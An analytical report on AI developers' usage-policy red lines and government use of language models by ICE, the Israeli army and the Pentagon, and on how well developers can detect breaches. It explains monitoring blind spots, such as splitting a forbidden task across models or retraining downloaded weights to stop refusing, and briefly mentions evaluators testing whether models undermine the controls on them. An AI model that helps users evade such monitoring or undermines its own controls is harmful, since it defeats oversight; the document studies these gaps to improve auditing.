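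FedScoop reported that Palantir appeared in the DHS inventory for the first time. One of its tools handles tips that people send to ICE online. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a large language model summarises each tip, and the software helps staff find urgent cases. Another tool, ELITE, uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. Officers check the output before deciding what to do, according to its DHS entry. ICE also uses a Palantir tool to help write and debug code, a use that the developers' policies generally allow.

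The tip and address tools are described only as using "commercially available" language models. Developers' policies differ, so without the model's name an analyst can't tell which policy applies or whether ICE broke it. Anthropic forbids using Claude to suggest whom to investigate, and a model that marks some tips as urgent comes close to doing that. OpenAI bans unauthorized monitoring and profiling, while xAI has no general clause on surveillance.

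DHS rated the tip tool "not high-impact". Under federal rules, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. But if 1,000 tips arrived in a day and staff had time to read only 200, the model's labels would largely determine which 200 they read, even if people made every later decision. Someone reading the inventory for harmful uses could easily skip the entry because of its rating.

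ELITE comes closest to a headline red line, the one against mass surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reported that agents can use it to choose neighbourhoods for raids, with data from the health department and other government sources. Mapping everyone in a city whom ICE might deport could be mass surveillance, even though extracting an address from one man's warrant is not. The model would have supplied some of the addresses, so whether this use crosses the line depends on whether the line applies to the model's task or to the whole system. It is also unclear whether red lines that the companies announced in talks with the Pentagon bind ICE, which belongs to a different department.

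Besides the names of models, the inventory leaves out sensitive uses, and DHS (2025) commits to listing the rest only "to the extent practicable". An entry can also disappear while the work continues. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites an American Immigration Council report that DHS marked some programmes inactive in 2025 while moving their functions into larger platforms from companies such as Palantir. TechRadar's *Palantir awarded $1 billion DHS contract for AI and data analytics rollout* reports that a newer agreement, worth up to $1 billion, lets DHS agencies buy Palantir's software without a separate competition each time. That will probably give outsiders fewer tender documents to read.

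Federal inventories do not cover city and state police. The best-known police errors involve facial recognition, which has led several departments to arrest the wrong people, as the Internet Governance Project noted. ICE's own app, Mobile Fortify, similarly misidentified one woman twice during a raid. These errors came from specialised systems that a ban on facial recognition in Claude's usage policy does not affect, so they should not be counted in an estimate of Claude's exposure.

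### Israel's army and Microsoft

Israel's army gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* describes records showing that the army began buying GPT-4 in August 2023 and used 20 times as much after the Gaza war began that October. GPT-4 made up about a quarter of the AI services that the Defence Ministry bought from Microsoft in the first year of the war, and translation made up about half. The air force unit that manages databases of potential targets was an Azure customer, but the records don't show what any unit did with GPT-4.

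*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty translations from Arabic into Hebrew, although the army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check them. Most customers can translate text without breaking any rule, and the harm comes from what the army does with the translation.

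Growth in use is a poor guide to harm. Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its pre-war level, while +972's records show its use of Azure's AI services at 64 times that level. The figures come from different records, and neither measures how many people were hurt.

Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli army had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the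 Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25 it withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from the unit.

The investigators examined Microsoft's business records but not the stored data. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The public therefore still doesn't know what the AI services did with the calls, or whether those services included an OpenAI model. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cited press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

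This is the only case here in which a provider cut off a government over mass surveillance. Microsoft did so under its ordinary terms of service. The headline red lines that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced would not have covered this case, because the people under surveillance were not in the United States.

### Whether the lines are symbolic or effective

Critics can take these cases as proof that the red lines are symbolic, because governments do so much harmful work that is nowhere close to what the lines forbid. Defenders can reply that governments avoid the forbidden uses because the red lines are effective.

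On weapons, the critics have the better case so far. A person had to select each target in Iran, but Pentagon policy already required that, so Anthropic's red line may have changed nothing. The nearest known use is the drone-swarm trial that Shoker discussed, where OpenAI's models were there to interpret spoken commands, not to choose whom to attack.

The surveillance line seems to have mattered more. If thezvi's account of the negotiations is right, it kept the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. Google and xAI have since agreed to looser terms that allow this. If the Pentagon now runs such analyses on their models, Anthropic's line was preventing them, but if it never does, the line was probably symbolic.

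The absence of reported breaches is weak evidence that secret programmes have complied. Suppose agencies had crossed a line ten times, with a 10% chance each time that the public would find out. The chance that the public had heard of none of them would be 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If each crossing had a 50% chance of becoming public, the figure would be 0.1%. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence of compliance in a war that involves thousands of people than in a data programme run by a few analysts with security clearances.

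### Why there is no reliable percentage

A percentage based on these cases, such as "the red lines cover 0% of government use", would be misleading. Reporters looked closely at Claude because of its maker's dispute with the Pentagon, and Axios could not tell whether the military had used other models in Venezuela. The cases also differ enormously in scale, but an inventory lists a coding assistant and a tool for finding people to deport as one entry each.

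The people who describe these systems often have something to gain. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief called the Iran operation the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. When Bloomberg asked about the school, Palantir stressed the limits of its responsibility.

Official findings could correct such accounts, but governments can withhold them. In July members of Congress demanded the results of the Minab investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October senior officials were planning to withhold the results until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

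For Iran, the most useful records would be Maven's logs, if they record which model produced each recommendation, how long a person spent checking it and what that person changed. An inspector with the right clearance could match the logs to the military's findings on civilian deaths and publish only the totals. The inspector could use a random sample of about 400 of the 13,000 targets to estimate the share of recommendations Claude contributed to, within five percentage points. But that sample would have only a 3% chance of including the Minab school, so the inspector should also examine every strike with suspected civilian deaths.

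For immigration, DHS could add to its inventory the model's name, the contract that supplied it, the number of people affected and how often staff followed the output. Police departments would need to publish inventories too. In Israel's case, an independent auditor would have to see the data that Microsoft's investigators did not open. Until such records exist, the documented uses can be sorted only provisionally. In the table, "full policy" means the developer's or cloud provider's public rules, before any government exception.

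| Use | Model and channel | What the model did | Rule it falls under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro raid | Claude, reportedly through Palantir | Unknown; possibly intelligence analysis | Probably full policy only; the Pentagon's exception allowed intelligence analysis |
| Iran war, intelligence analysis | Claude in Palantir's Maven | Helped to assess intelligence | Full policy only where it tracked people; exception allowed it |
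| Iran war, target selection | Claude in Palantir's Maven | Sped up the process; direct role in choosing targets disputed | Full policy only; unclear whether the exception allowed it |
| ICE tip sorting | Unnamed model through Palantir | Summarised tips | Not a red line; full policy depends on the developer |
| ICE address extraction (ELITE) | Unnamed models through Palantir | Extracted addresses from records | Unclear; could approach the surveillance line if the whole system counts |
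| ICE coding help | Unnamed model through Palantir | Helped to write and debug code | Neither |
| Israeli storage of Palestinians' phone calls | Azure storage and AI services; OpenAI's part unknown | Unknown | Full policy only (Microsoft's) |
| Israeli army's other use of GPT-4 | OpenAI's model through Azure | Unknown | Cannot be classified |

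## Whether breaches can be detected

Developers can detect some breaches in their own apps and APIs, but few on other companies' clouds and almost none once someone has downloaded a model. OpenAI says it can also verify its red lines on the Pentagon's classified networks, but outsiders cannot check this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports what share of breaches it catches in any channel, and the enforcement factor in the coverage formula depends heavily on that share.

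### What a developer can see

A developer can monitor use most closely on its own services. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says the company looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Staff may review what the software flags, and outsiders can report misuse. OpenAI can then warn a user, limit their access or close the account. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes combining automated detection with user reports, for some features of the Claude app.

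Investigators can use stored conversations to follow up a tip and look for connected accounts. Some business customers arrange for the developer not to keep their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, but if a bank reports a scam a month later, investigators have no conversations to read.

| Channel | What the developer can inspect | What it can easily miss |
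|---|---|---|
| Own app or API, conversations stored | Requests, answers and account history | What the user does with an answer |
| Own API, no data retention | Requests and answers during processing | Patterns that take weeks to emerge |
| Cloud provider's copy | Often only how much customers use the model | Most misuse, unless the provider reports it |
| Reseller or integrator | Many people's requests under one account | Who sent which request |
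| Classified network | What the contract and security rules allow | Secret programmes its staff can't enter |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Anything that nobody reports |

A cloud provider may be able to monitor use that the developer can't, as Microsoft may with OpenAI's models on Azure. Nobody can monitor what users do with weights they have downloaded. These users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer will find out only if somebody else does first.

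Even with full access, rare breaches are hard to find. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. It would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewers would need roughly 3,400 hours to check them all. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more breaches.

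### Harmless requests with forbidden uses

A pizza chain planning deliveries and an immigration agency planning raids might both ask a model to group 10,000 addresses by neighbourhood. No classifier could tell the two requests apart from the text alone, because the difference lies in what the customer does with the answer.

Many of the rules depend on facts that don't appear in what Claude reads or writes. For example, the code that Claude reads doesn't show whether a system's owner has agreed to a security test. Claude's advice on a job applicant would be the same whether the required human reviewer spent an hour on it or never opened it.

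A user can also divide a forbidden job into harmless parts. To track a former girlfriend, a man could ask one model to read the street signs in her holiday photos, another to convert the times of her posts, and a third to draw a map. Each developer would see an ordinary request. Investigators can detect breaches more easily when they can review a whole account. For example, thousands of invented personas, like those on the fake dating apps in China, are easier to recognise as fraud when seen together.

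Child abuse images are the main exception, since they are illegal whatever the user plans to do with them. A match with a list of digital fingerprints of known images is therefore strong evidence by itself. No comparable list exists for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*.

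Anthropic's ban totals combine breaches of the usage policy with bans for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve or for breaking its other terms, so the sixteenfold increase doesn't show that misuse rose sixteenfold. One reseller who opens a thousand accounts can add a thousand bans. More users, stricter rules and better detection could also have contributed to the increase.

Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, although some wrongly banned users will have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

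Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from hash-matching, which finds copies of catalogued images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the same six months but gives no totals for bans or appeals. The difference may reflect how many people use each service and what they upload, so it doesn't show that OpenAI detects a larger share of breaches.

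Calculating a detection rate requires an estimate of the breaches that nobody noticed. A developer that bans a million accounts for real misuse has caught half of such accounts if it missed another million, and a tenth if it missed nine million. The published figure would be one million either way. A fall in bans is also ambiguous, because misuse may have become rarer or the people responsible may have learned to hide it.

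### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions and some of the companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

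The developers did better on usage policies, averaging 69%. But two of the five points in that category were for stating who may use a model and for what, and every company earned those. Two others were for explaining how the company enforces its policy and for publishing enforcement statistics, and the last was for explaining regional differences. Only Anthropic earned all five. OpenAI earned three, so it must have missed at least one of the two on enforcement. Meta earned only the two for its published rules.

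OpenAI became less open about enforcement after 2024. That year it described its reviewers, classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model could refuse to make an image that might break the rules. OpenAI's May 2026 page on content moderation restores much of the missing description, but not the statistics.

A high score on the index shows that a company publishes information, not that it catches many breaches. Anthropic earned full marks on its usage policy even though it can't read most of what customers send to Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to the index, no company published detailed usage figures for its main model, so outsiders can't calculate the number of bans per million conversations.

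### Verifying red lines on classified networks

OpenAI says the arrangement for its Pentagon deployment will "enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly because it can run and update its own classifiers.

This is partly right for autonomous weapons. If the weights stay on servers that OpenAI can inspect, it can confirm that nobody has copied them onto a drone. But a drone with a working data link could send pictures to a model in a data centre and fire at the coordinates the model sent back. Jamming would make this unreliable, which is one reason to put the model on the drone, but it wouldn't make it impossible. OpenAI's classifier might recognise a request to find targets, but it couldn't tell from the request whether an officer had to approve each shot, which the red line depends on.

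Surveillance would be harder to catch. Suppose an analyst asks the model for a database query that finds every phone present at two protests. The analyst needs to tell the model only how the database is organised, and can then run the query in ordinary software on the records of three million people without sending any of them to the model. The classifier could check only a few lines of code, which could just as easily be used to count visitors to two recruitment fairs.

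OpenAI's security-cleared staff could ask what a query was for. The company says that engineers will work with the government and that safety researchers will be "in the loop", but in its public account it doesn't say how many there will be, which records they can read or whether officials must answer their questions. If ten researchers each read 200 requests a day and the military sent a million a day, they would see 0.2% of the total. A security clearance also doesn't give staff access to every secret programme.

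OpenAI does its own verification, independently of the Pentagon, so the public would have to trust a supplier to look hard for breaches by its own customer. Secrecy might also prevent OpenAI from describing any breaches it found. Classifiers and staff with security clearances can raise the chance of catching an obvious breach, but they don't let OpenAI verify that none has occurred.

Anthropic seems to have had far less information for detecting breaches than OpenAI, since the California court found that it couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. This supports OpenAI's criticism of developers that relied mainly on usage policies. But the evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from the company itself, whereas a judge made the finding about Anthropic after examining both sides' evidence.

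Claude's training gave Anthropic some influence, since a model can refuse a request even on a network that its developer can't see. A refusal may prevent a breach, but Anthropic would have no record of the attempt. It also wouldn't learn about requests that Claude should have refused but didn't.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

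Most of the work they have described concerns how models behave, not what customers do with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR's first published assessment under the Anthropic arrangement examined how much AI speeds up the company's research.

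The safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI mentions could include the classifiers it uses to watch customers. But testing a classifier is different from checking whether a particular agency has used a model to track protesters. None of these announcements includes auditing government use among an evaluator's tasks.

The evaluators' access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI had fallen short of the pledge.

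METR had more access at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

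Auditors of customer use would need the same right, because both the developer and the customer might want something removed. Readers could then tell whether the auditors found no breaches or weren't allowed to look for them.

### A Senate bill on reporting to the Pentagon

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to report far more to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and major vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

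These reports might reveal that a model has evaded its safeguards or that a spy has copied a model, but they would do little to reveal a breach by the Pentagon itself. The required information mainly concerns the contractor's security and the model's behaviour, and the company would send it to the department whose conduct was in question.

Congress could set similar deadlines for reports in the other direction. A developer or official with good reason to think the military had crossed a contractual limit could have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon's inspector general and the relevant congressional committees. This would let a cleared OpenAI engineer report a concern without publishing military secrets, but somebody would still have to notice the breach.

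### Checking from outside

Researchers could measure detection directly by breaking the rules on purpose. They might build a mock tracking app that uses the location data of consenting volunteers, then run it from 100 accounts in each of several channels, such as Anthropic's API, Amazon, Google Cloud and a reseller. They could then compare how many accounts the developer or provider stopped in each channel, and how quickly. If the developer or provider stopped 60 accounts in one channel, the detection rate there for that kind of misuse would probably be between 50% and 70%. If they stopped none, the rate would probably be below about 3%.

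Developers would have to promise not to sue the testers, and the staff who monitor accounts couldn't know which accounts were tests. The results would apply only to misuse that resembled the tests, and a skilled intelligence agency would probably be harder to catch than a graduate student with a script. On classified networks, the inspector general would have to run the tests, using invented people and places.

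An auditor could estimate how many breaches a developer misses by sampling the conversations that its software didn't flag. Suppose the developer finds 1,000 breaches in a month. The auditor reads 10,000 of the 10 million unflagged conversations and finds two more breaches. That suggests about 2,000 missed breaches and a detection rate of one third, but because the estimate is based on only two cases, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 81%. If the auditor read 100,000 conversations and found 20 breaches, the range would narrow to 24–45%.

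Removing names would protect users but could also remove evidence of a breach. An auditor can't judge the request to group 10,000 addresses without knowing whether a pizza chain or a police force sent it. The auditor would therefore need to know the type of customer and see other requests from the same account. Even then, the sample would miss breaches that happen entirely outside the conversation, so auditors should ask some customers to show what they did with the answers.

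Contracts' monitoring terms should also be public. For OpenAI's Pentagon deal, they would show who keeps the logs and for how long, who receives a classifier's alerts, and whether OpenAI's staff can question an official. In March, OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials. That group could agree on a minimum set of records for every supplier to keep, so that an agency couldn't avoid scrutiny by switching to a model with fewer logs.

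For downloaded models, almost the only evidence of breaches is reports from victims, employees and journalists. Such reports matter in other channels too. For example, the Guardian's report led Microsoft to investigate the Israeli unit.

Such reports can also help estimate what developers miss. If banks identified 200 accounts that scammers had used and the developer had already banned 50 of them, the estimate would be that the developer catches about a quarter of all scammers' accounts. That estimate would be too high if scammers who fool the developer also tend to fool the banks.

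### Privacy and secrecy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a developer that stores and reads all of it to catch stalkers is itself conducting surveillance on a large scale. Governments can also request the stored records, which could help them carry out surveillance of their own. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or other material, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies.

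Privacy is a good reason not to keep every request, but it doesn't rule out sampling. A developer could check requests automatically, delete most of them quickly and give an auditor a small random sample in a secure room. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, so developers can study use on a large scale without publishing what individuals said.

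The privacy objection is much weaker for government customers because an agency has no personal privacy to protect, although the people in its files do. An auditor would not need to see protesters' names to examine why officials searched for their phones.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Google told the index's researchers that some disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers, but its reasons mostly concerned training data, computing power and model design. Those reasons don't justify withholding the number of accounts a developer banned for fraud. Detection rates are more sensitive, because a scammer who learned that one cloud service catches only 5% of fraud could switch to it. A developer could give exact rates to a regulator, and publish broad ranges once it had improved the channel where detection is weakest.

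Military secrecy is harder to get around, because a single request to a model may reveal a target or an informant. Only people with the right clearances can examine such requests, and they can't publish what they read. But they could publish how many requests they examined, which programmes they couldn't access, and how many breaches they found, without revealing where the next strike will be.
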